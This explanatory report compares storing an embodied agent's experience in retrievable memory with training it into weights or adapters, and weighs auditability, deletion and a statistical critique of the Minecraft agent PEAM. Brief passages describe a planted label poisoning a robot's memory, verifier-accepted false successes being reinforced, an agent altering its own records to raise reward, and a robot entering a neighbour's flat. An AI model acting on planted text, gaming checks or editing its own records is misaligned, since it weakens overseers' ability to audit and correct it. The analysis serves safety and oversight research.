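# Risks of storing an embodied agent's experience in its model parameters instead of retrievable memory

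## Two places an embodied agent can keep its experience

An embodied agent is an AI system that perceives and acts in a physical or simulated world. Examples include a robot arm that loads a dishwasher and a program that plays Minecraft. Most such agents now run on a large neural network, a model whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set these weights by training the network before the agent starts work. The agent keeps no lasting record of what happens afterwards unless the developers give it a place to store that experience.

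Developers have two main ways to keep an embodied agent's experience. The agent can write it to a store outside the model and search that store when it acts, or the developers can train the model further on the experience, which changes the weights. Developers tend to discuss this choice in terms of speed, cost and skill. It also affects safety, because it affects what people can examine to learn why a robot behaves as it does, and what they can change to stop the behavior.

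### Two pulls at a drawer

In a hypothetical example, a kitchen robot receives the instruction "get the whisk from the second drawer". It grips the left end of the handle and pulls. The drawer slides out two centimetres, twists in its runners and jams. The robot pushes it shut, grips the middle of the handle and pulls again, more slowly, and the drawer opens.

The robot probably runs on a vision-language-action model, or VLA, which turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, explain that developers start with a model already trained on images and text from the web, then train it to output movements. At each step the VLA receives camera images, the instruction and, usually, readings of the robot's joints. Most VLAs receive only the current images and readings. Once the robot has pushed the drawer shut, such a model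 has almost the same input as before the first pull, and nothing in that input would lead it to try a different grip.

The record of one attempt is a trajectory: what the agent observed, what it did and how the attempt ended. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, write it as

τ = (s₀, o₀, a₀, s₁, o₁, a₁, …, s_T)

where s is the state of the world at each step, o is the agent's observation of it, a is the action, and T marks the end. A real robot can log the observations and the actions, but not the full state. If a spatula had wedged itself behind the drawer front and slipped free between the two pulls, that fact belongs to s, and the camera may never show it.

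The agent has two trajectories from the drawer task, and a verifier must label one a failure and the other a success. The verifier may be a simulator check, a sensor, a person or another model. In this example, it is a model that judges from the last camera image whether the drawer is open.

### The experience as an entry

An external memory stores experience outside the model as separate entries. The robot's software might write: "The second drawer jams when pulled by the end of the handle. Pushing it shut, gripping the middle and pulling slowly worked on the second attempt." It computes an index key for the entry, often a list of numbers built so that similar situations get similar lists. When someone asks for a ladle from the same drawer a week later, the software computes a key for the new situation, finds the entries with the closest keys and adds their text to the model's input, next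 to the instruction and the images. The model's weights don't change during this process, so deleting the entry removes the advice.

Hu and colleagues divide this cycle into three operations. Formation turns raw experience into a candidate entry, evolution merges it with older entries or resolves conflicts between them, and retrieval fetches the entries that suit the current task. An entry can be a sentence, an image, a whole trajectory or program code. The store can also have levels. *HiMEM* (2026), for example, arranges a robot's past episodes by task, by subgoal and by single action.

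Robots have already done something close to the drawer example, over shorter spans. In *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026), robots had to open fridges without any clear sign of which way the door swung. A VLA without memory kept repeating a failed strategy, while the same VLA with recent video in its input was much better at switching after a failure. The researchers had to train that ability, using human demonstrations in which a correction followed a failed attempt, so the weights held the habit of switching and the input held the particular failure. The video memory lasts only for one episode, so the robot would start afresh the next day. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses text as memory. Its robot logs show that after a missed grasp the model can record that the object is not secured, then issue a subtask to reopen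 the gripper and try again. The logs are examples and don't measure how often this works.

### The same experience in the weights

The other route starts from the same two trajectories. Developers, or software acting for them, select the attempts worth learning from. The second pull qualifies because the verifier returned "yes." They cut it into training examples, each pairing what the robot observed at one moment with the movement it then made. A training program runs the model on those observations, compares its output with the recorded movements and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. The failed pull can be useful too. Kadam and Parsa describe systems that train on failures by giving the model a rating of how good each episode or action was. Training selected stored experience into the weights is called consolidation.

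Changing every weight of a large model is expensive and can damage older skills. Developers therefore often freeze the model and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights on top. A common type is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. In the notation of *SEES* (2026), which presents a robot system that trains on its own failures, an adapted layer has the weights

W = W₀ + (α/r) B A

Here W₀ is the layer's original table of weights, which stays frozen. B and A are two thin tables that training fills in, r is their narrow dimension, and α scales their effect. If W₀ is 4,000 by 4,000, it contains 16 million numbers; with r = 16, B and A together contain 128,000. Developers can save B and A as a separate file and attach, swap or remove them.

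When the robot next encounters the drawer, the model receives images and an instruction and outputs a grip on the middle of the handle. No software searches for past experiences, and the input doesn't mention a jam. The experience has become parametric memory, meaning that it affects behaviour because developers trained the model's weights on it. That training might also make the robot grip other drawers in the middle, including some where that is a bad idea.

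Hu and colleagues sort agent memory by what carries it. External entries are "token-level" memory, made of separate units that people can read and edit. Parametric memory is stored in the model's weights. Between the two is latent memory, the internal numerical states that a model computes as it runs and keeps for later use. People cannot read these states as text, but they remain separate from the weights. The survey classes adapters as "external parametric memory" because they sit outside the original weights, but this label can mislead. An adapter is easier to remove than a change to the whole model, but it contains no individual entries that a person could read, and experience can be added to it only through training. It therefore belongs with parametric memory for any question about reading what an agent has learned.

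The same survey also sorts memory by purpose. Factual memory includes the whisk's location in the second drawer, experiential memory includes how to free the drawer when it sticks, and working memory holds the fact that the drawer is already open during the current task. Experiential memory is the kind robot developers most want to turn into skill.

### Why developers want consolidation

Everything an agent retrieves lengthens the model's input, which then takes longer to process. The delay is a nuisance for a chatbot, but a robot with its hand on a moving drawer has perhaps a few hundred milliseconds to respond. Torne and colleagues measured the delay when a VLA encodes past camera frames one by one, and found that it passed the limit for dexterous work after only a few time steps. They compressed the video to reduce the delay. Google DeepMind's game-playing agent in *SIMA 2* (2025) has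 a short memory because it must keep its input small to respond quickly. In *PEAM*, Guo, Gong and colleagues (2026) cite input length and delay as reasons to train a Minecraft agent's experience into adapters.

An entry also helps only if the search finds it. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (Guo, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in agents that handle images, sound and other media, distinguishes between missing the relevant memory and retrieving it but applying it wrongly. If the kitchen has new drawer fronts, the search may no longer find the old entry. A skill trained into the weights needs no search, although the agent may still respond badly to the new fronts.

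A written note such as "pull slowly" leaves out most of what the arm did. Torne and colleagues point out that language alone loses the exact grasp angle and height that a robot needs to correct a slipped grasp. Stored video or joint readings keep more of this detail but make the input longer. This seems the strongest reason to put motor skill into weights, and it applies much less to facts such as where the whisk is.

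Many papers support the case with an analogy from neuroscience. Complementary learning systems theory holds that the brain has a fast store in the hippocampus for single episodes and a slow store in the neocortex for general knowledge, which is spread across many connections. Replaying the episodes gradually builds up the knowledge in the slow store. *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (2026) argues that present memory systems for language models have "a sophisticated hippocampus and no neocortex", and adds an adapter to serve as the neocortex.

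The analogy also suggests a risk that engineers cite less often. In *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023) built a small mathematical model in which a "notebook" records experiences and replays them to a "student" that learns slowly. In a fully predictable environment, more replay always helped the student handle new cases. When the experiences contained noise, replay helped up to a point and then did harm, because the student learned the noise along with the pattern. In very unpredictable environments, any replay could hurt. The researchers propose that the brain consolidates a memory only where this improves generalisation. Their networks were simple and no robot was involved, so the result does not show how much to train a VLA. But the same problem could arise in the drawer example, because if the second pull worked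 because the spatula had slipped free, the grip on the middle of the handle was noise.

### Agents that already train on their own attempts

Researchers have already implemented consolidation. Kadam and Parsa report that reinforcement learning from deployment, in which a robot improves by trial and error on the job, has recently become practical at scale. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a VLA for physical robots partly on its own attempts to make espresso and fold laundry. The agent in *SIMA 2* improved in new virtual environments using only experience it had generated itself.

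*SEES* demonstrates the loop in a simulated kitchen. Its system splits long tasks into steps and counts how many failed runs stop at each one. It restores the simulator to moments just before the most troublesome step, and a language model writes a short program to check whether that step has succeeded. The robot then practises with this program as the verifier, and the training updates an adapter that related steps share. The system stores starting situations and failure counts and uses them to produce new attempts, whereas the drawer example trained on the old attempts themselves.

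In one case, training raised success on the troublesome step, placing a drumstick in a bowl, from 56% to 72%, and success on the whole task of storing leftovers from 6% to 10%. On multi-step tasks that the system had never trained on, three rounds raised one VLA's success rate from 3.5% to 6.1% and another's from 6.0% to 7.1%. The method works, but these long tasks still failed at least 90% of the time.

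Many designs use both kinds of memory. In their survey, Guo and colleagues describe VLA-Pro, a robot system that keeps a separate adapter for each task, along with a structured description of when it applies. The description covers the type of action, the shape of the object, the orientation of the gripper and the point of contact. The system compares the current situation with these descriptions, blends the best-matching adapters and attaches the blend to the model for the next movements. Because the lookup returns a set of weights, a technician could read the description of an adapter for a drawer task and still not know what the adapter would make the arm do.

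Other combinations use the two stores in sequence. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends that an agent first test and summarise its experience in external storage, then train only the verified memories into adapters. The jammed drawer would stay an entry in external storage until the new grip had worked often enough to justify training it into an adapter.

### Two worries

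Weights may be harder to inspect than entries. A technician can open the note about the drawer, see what it recommends and correct it. After consolidation, the technician has B and A, two tables of numbers that every attempt in the training batch helped to shape. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls parametric memory hard to audit and hard to delete from, and gives this as a reason most deployed agents favour stores that people can inspect. This is a general judgement about language-model agents rather than a measurement on robots.

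The other worry is a false success, a failed attempt that the verifier accepts as a success. Suppose the second pull bent a runner and the drawer stopped halfway, but it looked open from the camera's angle, so the verifier answered "yes". A false success can do damage in an external store too. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Always-On Agents* that an agent may replay a skill drawn from one successful trajectory in a situation where it no longer fits. When experience is trained into the weights, the bad pull becomes an example to imitate. The robot may then pull that way more often, the same verifier may pass those attempts as well, and the next round of training would include them.

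## The argument that weights are harder to inspect than stored entries

The argument starts from the point at which each kind of memory enters the agent's computation. External memory enters as input. In the notation of Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, slightly simplified, an agent with a store computes

y = π_θ([x; M(x)])

Here x is the current input, which for the kitchen robot is its camera images and the instruction. M(x) is the set of entries that the search returns for x, and the square brackets join x and M(x) into one input. π_θ is the model with weights θ, and its output y is a movement in the robot's case.

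Since the weights stay fixed, everything the robot has learned since delivery affects its movements through M(x). A technician can read the entries in M(x), change or remove one, and run the model again on the same images. If removing the drawer note shifts the grip from the middle of the handle to the end, the note made the difference. The test requires a log of the exact input and, if the model picks movements partly at random, the random numbers it used. It shows only what the model would output, since nobody can put the real drawer back exactly as it was.

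Parametric memory enters through θ itself. The simplest training rule is

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η∇ℓ(z_t; θ_t)

where z_t is the training example at step t and ℓ measures how far the model's output lies from the recorded movement. The gradient ∇ℓ lists, for every trainable weight, how fast ℓ would rise if that weight rose slightly, and η sets the size of the step. Practical training programs average over batches and use more elaborate steps, but they share this structure. Because the gradient covers every trainable weight, one pull at the drawer can shift most of the 128,000 numbers in an adapted layer by a tiny amount. The gradient also depends on θ_t. Every later step therefore starts from weights that the pull has already moved, so the pull alters what the robot learns from each experience after it.

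An example with a single weight shows why it is hard to trace or undo the effect of one experience. Suppose the weight stores the grip position, in centimetres to the right of the middle of the handle, and starts at 0. Each training step moves it halfway to the grip position in the training example (ℓ = ½(θ − z)² and η = ½). A bad pull at 8 cm moves the weight to 4, and a good pull at 2 cm then moves it to 3. Without the bad pull, the weight would now be 1. If the developers try to undo the bad pull by subtracting its step of 4, they get −1, because the step for the good pull had already corrected part of the error. To reach 1, they must go back to the weights from before the bad pull and repeat all later training without it. They also can't work out the weight's history from its final value, since two pulls at 4 cm would also have produced 3.

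### Five questions for an auditor

Two robots have learned from the false success in which the second pull bent a drawer runner. One keeps the lesson as a note, and the other has trained it into an adapter. A technician comes to find out why the drawers keep breaking.

A technician can find out what the first robot has stored by reading its note. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, calls experience "explicit" partly because people can read and edit it. No row of numbers in the adapter stands for the drawer, so the technician has to put the robot in front of various drawers and watch what it does, which gives reliable answers only about the drawers tested.

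To find which experience caused an action with the store, the technician can remove each of the few entries in M(x) and rerun the model. If two notes give the same advice, removing either may change nothing, so the technician has to try removing them together. Tracing a note back to the pull it came from also requires a recorded link. Ding and colleagues stress that an audit can use only the origins that the system recorded earlier, and of the 435 works they coded, 88 deal with auditing at all. With the adapter, the equivalent test is to retrain once for each suspect pull, leaving that pull out. Data attribution methods try to estimate the result with less computation.

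Comparing two copies of the memory store shows which notes have been added, altered or deleted since the last inspection. Du reports in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* that some teams find such a "memory diff" more useful for diagnosis than ordinary logs. Two copies of the adapter may differ in every number, and this can happen without any change in behaviour. For example, if someone doubles every number in the adapter's matrix B and halves every number in its matrix A, the product BA stays the same. Comparing the products avoids this problem and shows which layers changed, but the technician still has to test both versions on the same scenes to learn what the robot now does differently.

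To correct a single item in stored memory, the technician can rewrite the note to read "stop if the drawer resists; the second attempt bent a runner", and the next search will return the new text. Correcting the adapter means training it on better pulls and then checking that the robot still opens other drawers. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, describes methods that edit selected weights to change a single fact, and advises testing whether such an update affects only the intended behaviour. Testing a fact can begin with a few questions, but a grip has to be tried across handles, angles and loads.

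*Can it be deleted?* Deleting the note removes it from M(x), but copies may survive elsewhere. Ding and colleagues found that deletion commonly edits one index and leaves summaries and other derived records untouched. If the robot's software had already merged the note into a general lesson, such as "kitchen drawers open best from the middle", that lesson would remain. Deleting the experience exactly from the adapter requires the retraining described above. Removing the whole adapter is quick, but everything else the robot learned there is lost too. Du adds that once training has carried an experience into the weights, deleting the external entry no longer removes its influence, which affects robots with both kinds of memory.

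### How strongly researchers make the argument

Du asks where in the weights a user's birthday is stored, and notes that each new fact needs another round of training. Han and colleagues compare memory types by how well a system can prove what it remembers and remove it on request. They judge external stores best for recording origins, permissions and deletions, and parametric memory worst for auditing and deletion.

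Ding and colleagues make the claim most strongly, calling parametric memory "opaque to inspection, attribution, and deletion". They found that none of the weight-based systems they discuss offers a way to trace a behaviour to one update and reverse that update without replaying the training history. One of those systems is the Minecraft agent *PEAM*. Its developers, Guo and colleagues, say more cautiously that agents like theirs "may become harder to inspect" than agents with external memories.

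These are judgements based on reading the literature and building systems, and the surveys draw mostly on language-model agents. None of these researchers reports a test in which technicians diagnosed the same robot fault under both kinds of memory, so it is not known how much longer a diagnosis takes with weights or how often it fails.

DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks*, turns the concern into four design principles:

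1. People should be able to interpret an agent's memories.
2. Users should be able to add and delete memories.
3. Memories should have a format that users can isolate and detach from the rest of the system.
4. The agent should not be able to edit its memories.

In one of DeChant's examples, a household robot sees its owner borrow sugar from the neighbour. Later, when asked to bake cookies, the robot enters the neighbour's flat to fetch sugar because it did not understand that the owner had asked permission. Nobody can know before deployment which episodes an agent will collect or how it will reuse them, so people need to be able to find and remove episodes like this one. DeChant argues that this would be difficult if the memory were spread through the model, and notes that methods for removing information from trained language models were not yet reliable.

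DeChant offers no experiments and acknowledges two difficulties. Raw video is readable but too bulky to store over an agent's long working life, so most memories will be compressed, and people will have to interpret them through summaries or by asking questions. Storing memories in a detachable format may also make the agent less capable, since the human brain appears to spread episodic memories across many regions.

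An adapter does poorly against these principles. Users can detach it only as a whole, which removes every useful skill along with the sugar episode. Consolidation also fits awkwardly with the rule against self-editing. DeChant supports the rule because an agent rewarded according to its own records might raise its reward by altering them. A robot whose software chooses experiences and trains on them changes its own memory in every round, even if no part of the system is meant to falsify records.

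### The case against retrieval alone

Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, defend training on experience. They don't dispute that external stores are easier to audit and reverse, and they say retrieval was the right choice to ship, but they argue that developers mistake it for learning. If an agent only writes and retrieves notes, its weights never change, however many sessions it completes (θ_t = θ_0). The agent may do much better with its notes, but without them it is only as competent as it was on the first day. They compare this to a person who writes a lesson in a diary and can use it only after thinking to look it up. Similarly, a robot that has noted not to pull the end of a drawer handle will do so again if its search misses the note.

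They support the complaint with a theorem about how many examples each approach needs. Imagine 40 properties a drawer can have, such as a bar handle, worn runners or a heavy load, and suppose the right pull depends on a combination of two. In general there are k properties and N = k(k − 1)/2 pairs, here 780. The agent has experience of n pairs, and the test covers all of them. Xu and colleagues assume that the frozen model, shown examples from its store, gets at most a fraction ᾱ of the unseen pairs right. Even if it answers every stored pair correctly, its accuracy is at most

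n/N + (1 − n/N) ᾱ

To reach a target accuracy of 1 − δ, the retrieval agent therefore needs at least

n ≥ N (1 − δ − ᾱ)/(1 − ᾱ)

stored pairs. With ᾱ = 0.6 and a target of 90%, that is three quarters of all pairs, or 585. With 80 properties it is 2,370, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of k. A learner that finds the underlying rule needs a number of examples that depends on d, a measure of how complex the possible rules are, and on the accuracy and confidence required. If the rule is simple, d may stay small while k grows, and training then needs far fewer examples.

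The bound depends on ᾱ. It disappears if the model can work out the rule from a few retrieved examples and reaches 90% on unseen pairs. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measuring ᾱ on held-out pairs before applying the theorem. On the training side, the true rule must belong to the family the learner can represent, and the learner must suit that family. The theorem does not establish that a VLA trained on a few hundred drawer pulls is such a learner. Xu and colleagues report no experiment with a leading model that gives both approaches the same compute, and they accept that their performance claim would fail in any domain where a fixed model with retrieval performs as well under equal conditions.

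They answer four objections:

- **Longer inputs will close the gap.** They agree that more examples in the input can raise ᾱ, but the weights still don't change.
- **Models already extract rules from examples in their input.** They accept this too, and reply that the rule is lost when the examples are withheld.
- **Notes, skills and rules differ only in how far they compress experience.** They reply that a written rule can generalise perfectly well, yet the agent has it only while someone supplies the text.
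- **A system can learn what to retrieve.** They count a retrieval policy trained on experience as a form of lasting adaptation in its own right.

Xu and colleagues' other argument concerns security. Suppose someone tapes a label inside a drawer that reads "always pull as hard as possible", and the robot's software saves the text as advice. That single encounter can affect every later session in which the search returns the entry. If each contact with outside material has probability p of leaving such an entry, the chance of at least one after n contacts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in a thousand, the chance reaches about 95% after 3,000 contacts, assuming that contacts are independent and that nobody detects or deletes the entries. With memory in the weights, the label must also get through training before it has a lasting effect on behaviour, but Xu and colleagues warn that a poisoned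 experience can do so. It may then do wider damage and be harder to find and reverse. They decline to rank either memory as safer overall and recommend using both, with retrieval as the default and a separately controlled path into the weights.

The frozen weights that Xu and colleagues object to are an advantage for an auditor. If the weights never change (θ_t = θ_0), the results of testing the bare model on the first day are still valid on day 1,000, and everything learned in between is in the store. The paper gives a reason to accept the drawbacks of parametric memory in some tasks, but it doesn't refute the argument that weights are harder to inspect than stored entries.

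### What a readable entry leaves out

The inspection argument has a weakness, because an agent with external memory still relies on its weights θ to produce its output, y = π_θ([x; M(x)]). A technician can read the advice that went into the model but can't see how the model turned "pull slowly" into a movement, or whether the advice had any effect.

Zhao and colleagues altered the material that agents retrieved and measured whether their performance changed. They tested four agent designs with 13 language models in nine environments, including ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Success usually fell sharply when they emptied past trajectories or swapped them for unrelated ones, but doing the same to short written lessons had little effect in most tasks. One agent, which carried out tasks on websites, relied only on written lessons. Removing the lessons lowered its success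 rate, but replacing their content with strings of symbols made almost no difference, so the agent had benefited from the presence of a block of text but very little from its content.

The lessons sometimes did harm. Zhao and colleagues examined tasks that an agent completed without a lesson but failed with one. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on map tasks, half of these failures came from jumping to a conclusion the lesson suggested, often without checking it. A robot that reads "the middle grip works" and skips the check for resistance would make the same kind of mistake. However, the study did not test a physical robot, and a VLA may use retrieved text differently from a language model.

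The drawer note is a short lesson of this kind. A technician who reads it and sees the robot grip the middle may credit the note, even if the model would have gripped there anyway. Zhao and colleagues could discover the gap only because the experience was stored outside the weights, where they could scramble it and rerun the agent within minutes. Reading an entry is weak evidence of its influence, but that influence is easy to measure when the entry can be edited.

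In long tasks, a retrieved entry may not affect what the agent does. *REM* (2026), a study of memory for coding agents, reports that agents use only a fraction of the experience placed in their input. It attributes this to retrieval that has no access to the running agent's state, so nothing manages an entry once it has been added to a run of hundreds of steps. A kitchen robot could retrieve the drawer note at the start of a clean-up and reach the drawer long after the note had stopped affecting its actions.

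A store also becomes harder to inspect as it grows. Du notes that the common kind of store, which finds entries by similarity, scales to millions of records. At ten seconds each, a person would need about 2,800 hours to read one million notes. *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) warns that free-form text memories can become stale, redundant or contradictory as they grow, and that large collections are hard to validate or audit. The system it presents instead stores experience as program code tied to objects. When a store is large, nobody really knows what it contains as a whole, or which odd combination of entries the next search will return. A single action is still not much harder to explain, because M(x) holds only a few entries. Many of a robot's entries will be video or joint readings, which take longer to review than a sentence.

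### Which differences better tools could remove

When many experiences train the same weights in sequence, deleting one of them differs in principle from deleting a stored entry. Each experience affects every later update, so removing it exactly requires redoing the training that followed. Approximate methods may be close enough in practice. Developers could also give each experience its own adapter, but they would lose much of the generalisation that made training attractive.

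Weights alone can lack the information needed to trace an action to an experience. In the single-weight example, a value of 3 could come from pulls at 8 and 2 cm or from two pulls at 4 cm, and it is impossible to determine which by examining only the weight. With a complete record of the training, the question has a definite answer, and the remaining difficulty is the amount of computation needed to find or estimate it.

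The other three differences depend on tools. The weights fully determine the output, given the same input and the same random numbers where the model uses them. The weights therefore contain what an adapter stores and what changed between two versions, but the technician lacks a way to translate this into statements about drawers. The technician can correct an error without an exact account of the weights, provided the repair works on the faulty drawer and leaves the others alone. Tests can provide evidence of this but can't guarantee it for every drawer.

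Guo and colleagues ask developers of systems like *PEAM* to build auditing tools for trained skills and to keep a clear log of the experiences used to train the weights. Developers can build the tools later, but they have to keep the log during training because they cannot reconstruct it from the weights.

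## PEAM: a Minecraft agent that trains its experience into adapters

PEAM (Parametric Embodied Agent Memory) is a Minecraft agent that Guo and colleagues published in May 2026. They describe the whole process, from an attempt at a task to a change in the weights, in enough detail to show where errors could enter. Minecraft players gather materials, craft them into tools and fight monsters in a world made of blocks. PEAM plays by writing a short JavaScript program for each task, which a software bot runs in the game.

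PEAM takes its interface from *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an earlier agent with an external memory. Voyager has GPT-4 write the programs and saves the working ones to a skill library. For each new task, it retrieves the five most relevant programs and adds them to the model's input. PEAM, which uses Voyager as its main point of comparison, instead trains such programs into weights.

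### From task to program

PEAM combines two models. GPT-4o, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2024, is slow but can attempt any task. Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model that handles text and images, has three adapters, for crafting, gathering and combat. Each adapter contains about 83 million numbers. If the task is to craft a furnace, PEAM works as follows:

1. A router, which is a small text classifier, assigns the task to the craft category.
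2. If the craft adapter covers a suitable skill, the software switches it on and the small model writes a program.
3. The bot runs the program, and a verifier judges the result.
4. If the verifier rejects the result, or if no adapter applied in the first place, GPT-4o writes a program. The bot runs it and the verifier judges again.
5. The software adds the task, its category, the trajectory and the verdict to an episodic store, which is an external memory of past attempts.

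The verifier checks a program only after it has run. In Minecraft a bad program may waste some iron, but a kitchen robot could bend a drawer runner before the fallback begins. The fallback can also leave a failure unrecorded. In the published pseudocode, GPT-4o's attempt replaces the adapter's before step 5, so the store would record a success but not the adapter's mistake. The real software may keep both attempts.

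PEAM acts by writing programs, so a person can read what it is about to do, which they can't with a VLA that outputs joint movements. But a technician can read Voyager's stored programs before the agent reuses them, while PEAM's programs don't exist until the model writes them. The model also samples its output with some randomness, so it can write a different program the next time it does the same task.

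### Pairing a failure with its correction

The episodic store supplies two kinds of training material: programs that the verifier accepted, and pairs of a failed program and a later one that worked. An attempt counts as failed if the verifier still rejects it after the bot has used all its retries, normally four. The software then looks for an accepted attempt at the same task within the next five episodes. Both attempts must start with the same inventory, in the same type of terrain and the same cell of a 32-block grid, and during the same part of the day.

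A last filter compares the two programs in each pair. They must differ by at least three tokens (words or symbols of code), both must have the form that the bot's parser requires, and GPT-4o must confirm that they belong to the same category. The software discards any pair that fails and logs the reason. About 80 failures led to some 32 usable pairs, a yield of roughly 40%. The yield was about half for crafting and gathering, and about a quarter for combat. Navigation produced no pairs, because the bot usually failed there when the place it needed was out of reach, and no change to the program would have helped.

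The matching conditions make it less likely that a second attempt succeeds only because the surroundings changed, but they can't rule this out. They leave out the bot's health and any nearby monsters, so a revised combat program might win only because a second zombie had wandered off.

One accepted attempt is enough to serve as the correction. If that attempt was a false success, PEAM trains the model to favour one failed program over another. False failures can also do harm. Wang and colleagues report that Voyager's verifier sometimes missed a success, for instance by not recognising spider string as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider. In PEAM, a working program rejected this way could become the "failed" half of a pair, and training would then push the model away from it.

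### The training loss

PEAM trains one adapter at a time. For the adapter θ_c of category c, it minimises the sum of an imitation loss and a preference loss:

L(θ_c) = L_BC(θ_c) + λ L_DPO(θ_c), with λ = 1

BC stands for behavioural cloning, or imitation. This term falls as the model assigns a higher probability to each successive token of a successful program. DPO stands for direct preference optimisation, a common way to train language models on pairs of better and worse answers. For a task x with a corrected program τ⁺ and a failed program τ⁻, it is

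L_DPO = −log σ( β [ log (π_θ(τ⁺|x) / π_ref(τ⁺|x)) − log (π_θ(τ⁻|x) / π_ref(τ⁻|x)) ] )

averaged over the pairs. Here π_θ(τ|x) is the probability that the model with the adapter in training writes program τ, and π_ref is the same probability under a frozen copy from before the training round. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the difference counts.

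The preference loss depends only on the gap in probability between the two programs. If training makes the corrected program ten times less likely and the failed one a thousand times less likely, the loss still falls from 0.69 to 0.49, although the model has become worse at writing the program that works. *Rethinking DPO* (2025), an analysis of combined losses, discusses this drop in the preferred answer's probability as a known problem. Adding an imitation term counteracts the drop because it rewards a high absolute probability for the preferred answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also makes this point. *Rethinking DPO* warns that the model may overfit if the imitation term dominates.

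PEAM seems at real risk of overfitting. Each training run has 100 steps of 16 examples, but the pool holds only about 32 pairs across three categories, plus an unreported number of successful programs. A run may therefore train on one wrongly judged pair dozens of times.

### Which skills to train, and when

PEAM doesn't train on everything in the store. It gives each candidate skill s a score for "parameterization worthiness":

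PV(s) = 0.4 U_cost + 0.3 U_stab − 0.2 P_redun − 0.1 R_forget

- U_cost multiplies how often the agent is likely to need the skill by the length of its code. It estimates how much retrieval the training would save.
- U_stab is the skill's success rate multiplied by one minus the variance of its success across contexts.
- P_redun is the skill's greatest textual similarity to any skill already in the adapters.
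- R_forget is 1 if the skill's category already has a trained skill, and 0 otherwise.

No term measures how much harm the skill could do if it went wrong. The stability term depends on the verifier. If the verifier accepts every attempt at a skill, the success rate is 1 and the variance is 0, so the skill gets the highest possible stability score whether or not it works.

A high score isn't enough to start training. The skill must rank in the top half of current candidates, and its recent failure rate must have risen above its own earlier rate:

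Z(s) = (p_recent − p_baseline) / √( p(1 − p)(1/W + 1/B) ) > z_α

Here p_recent is the failure rate over the last W attempts, p_baseline is the rate over B earlier attempts, and p is the rate over both. With W = B = 10 and a 5% significance level, Z must exceed about 1.64 to set off the trigger. If a skill failed two of its ten baseline attempts, six failures in the last ten would set it off (Z = 1.83), but five would not (Z = 1.41).

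The trigger compares each skill with its own past, so the developers don't have to set a separate threshold for every kind of task. Guo and colleagues report that it needed 37% fewer training rounds than a fixed schedule to reach the same performance. But a skill that steadily fails 80% of the time never sets off the trigger. A skill that starts breaking things in a way the verifier accepts doesn't set it off either, because its recorded failure rate stays flat.

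The evidence for the worthiness score is harder to assess. Replacing the score with a simple rule that required 80% success and at least 15 retrievals lowered task success by 8.7 percentage points. That difference doesn't correspond to a whole number of the 33 trials in the main test, and the paper doesn't describe another sample.

### Twenty-three successes against eighteen

Guo and colleagues tested nine methods on 11 tasks, from crafting a table to defeating a skeleton with a bow, and ran each task three times. All methods used the same bot interface. Besides Voyager, the agents with external memory were a version of Optimus-1, which also retrieves images; MrSteve, which records where and when it saw things; and Reflexion, which writes notes about its failures. Three other methods trained weights that all skills shared. One used elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes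 to weights that mattered for earlier tasks.

| Method | Where it keeps experience | Successes in 33 trials | Craft performance lost after later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEAM | Three separate adapters | 23 | 0% |
| Optimus-1 version | External memory, with images | 20 | – |
| Voyager | External memory | 18 | – |
| EWC | Shared weights, with penalty | 17 | 43.3% |
| Single adapter | One shared adapter | 16 | 32.4% |
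| Full training | All the model's weights | 14 | 78.5% |
| MrSteve | External memory of places and times | 11 | – |
| Reflexion | Written notes | 9 | – |
| ReAct | None | 2 | – |

PEAM succeeded once more than Voyager on each of five tasks (the stone pickaxe, the furnace, the iron pickaxe, iron ore and coal), and the two tied on the other six. Their 95% confidence intervals overlap widely. Voyager's is 38.0% to 70.1%. Guo and colleagues report 53.0% to 83.4% for PEAM, but the Wilson formula, which they say they used, gives 52.7% to 82.6%.

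Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, because both agents faced the same tasks and random seeds. McNemar's test uses this pairing. It ignores trials in which both agents succeeded or both failed, and compares b, the trials that only PEAM won, with c, the trials that only Voyager won:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

The totals fix b − c at 5. The result is strongest if Voyager won no trial that PEAM lost, so that b = 5 and c = 0, which gives χ² = 5 and p of about 0.025. The exact version of the test, which suits such small numbers better, gives p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. Both p-values would rise if each agent won one more trial that the other lost. Guo and colleagues report p = 0.018, which the counts can't produce. A one-sided test doesn't produce it either, since it gives 0.013 when c = 0 and 0.029 when c = 1. The test also doesn't account for three runs of one task being less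 informative than three different tasks.

So the success rates are only weak evidence that PEAM outperforms retrieval. The three methods with shared weights all scored slightly below Voyager, which doesn't support the idea that training experience into weights helps by itself. PEAM can also call GPT-4o when an adapter fails, and Guo and colleagues don't report how many of the 23 successes the adapters achieved alone.

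The reduction in token use is much clearer. PEAM used about 4,600 tokens per task and Voyager about 31,200, a reduction of 85%, although this excludes training. The median time per model call fell from 5.5 to 3.2 seconds, but PEAM's fast route uses a much smaller model than Voyager's GPT-4o, so the memory design doesn't account for the whole speedup. Speed also depended heavily on hardware, and one step took around 2,000 seconds on a consumer graphics card running a compressed version of the model. The paper's appendices are inconsistent about whether the 3.2 seconds required one data-centre processor or eight.

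### How far separate adapters limit the damage

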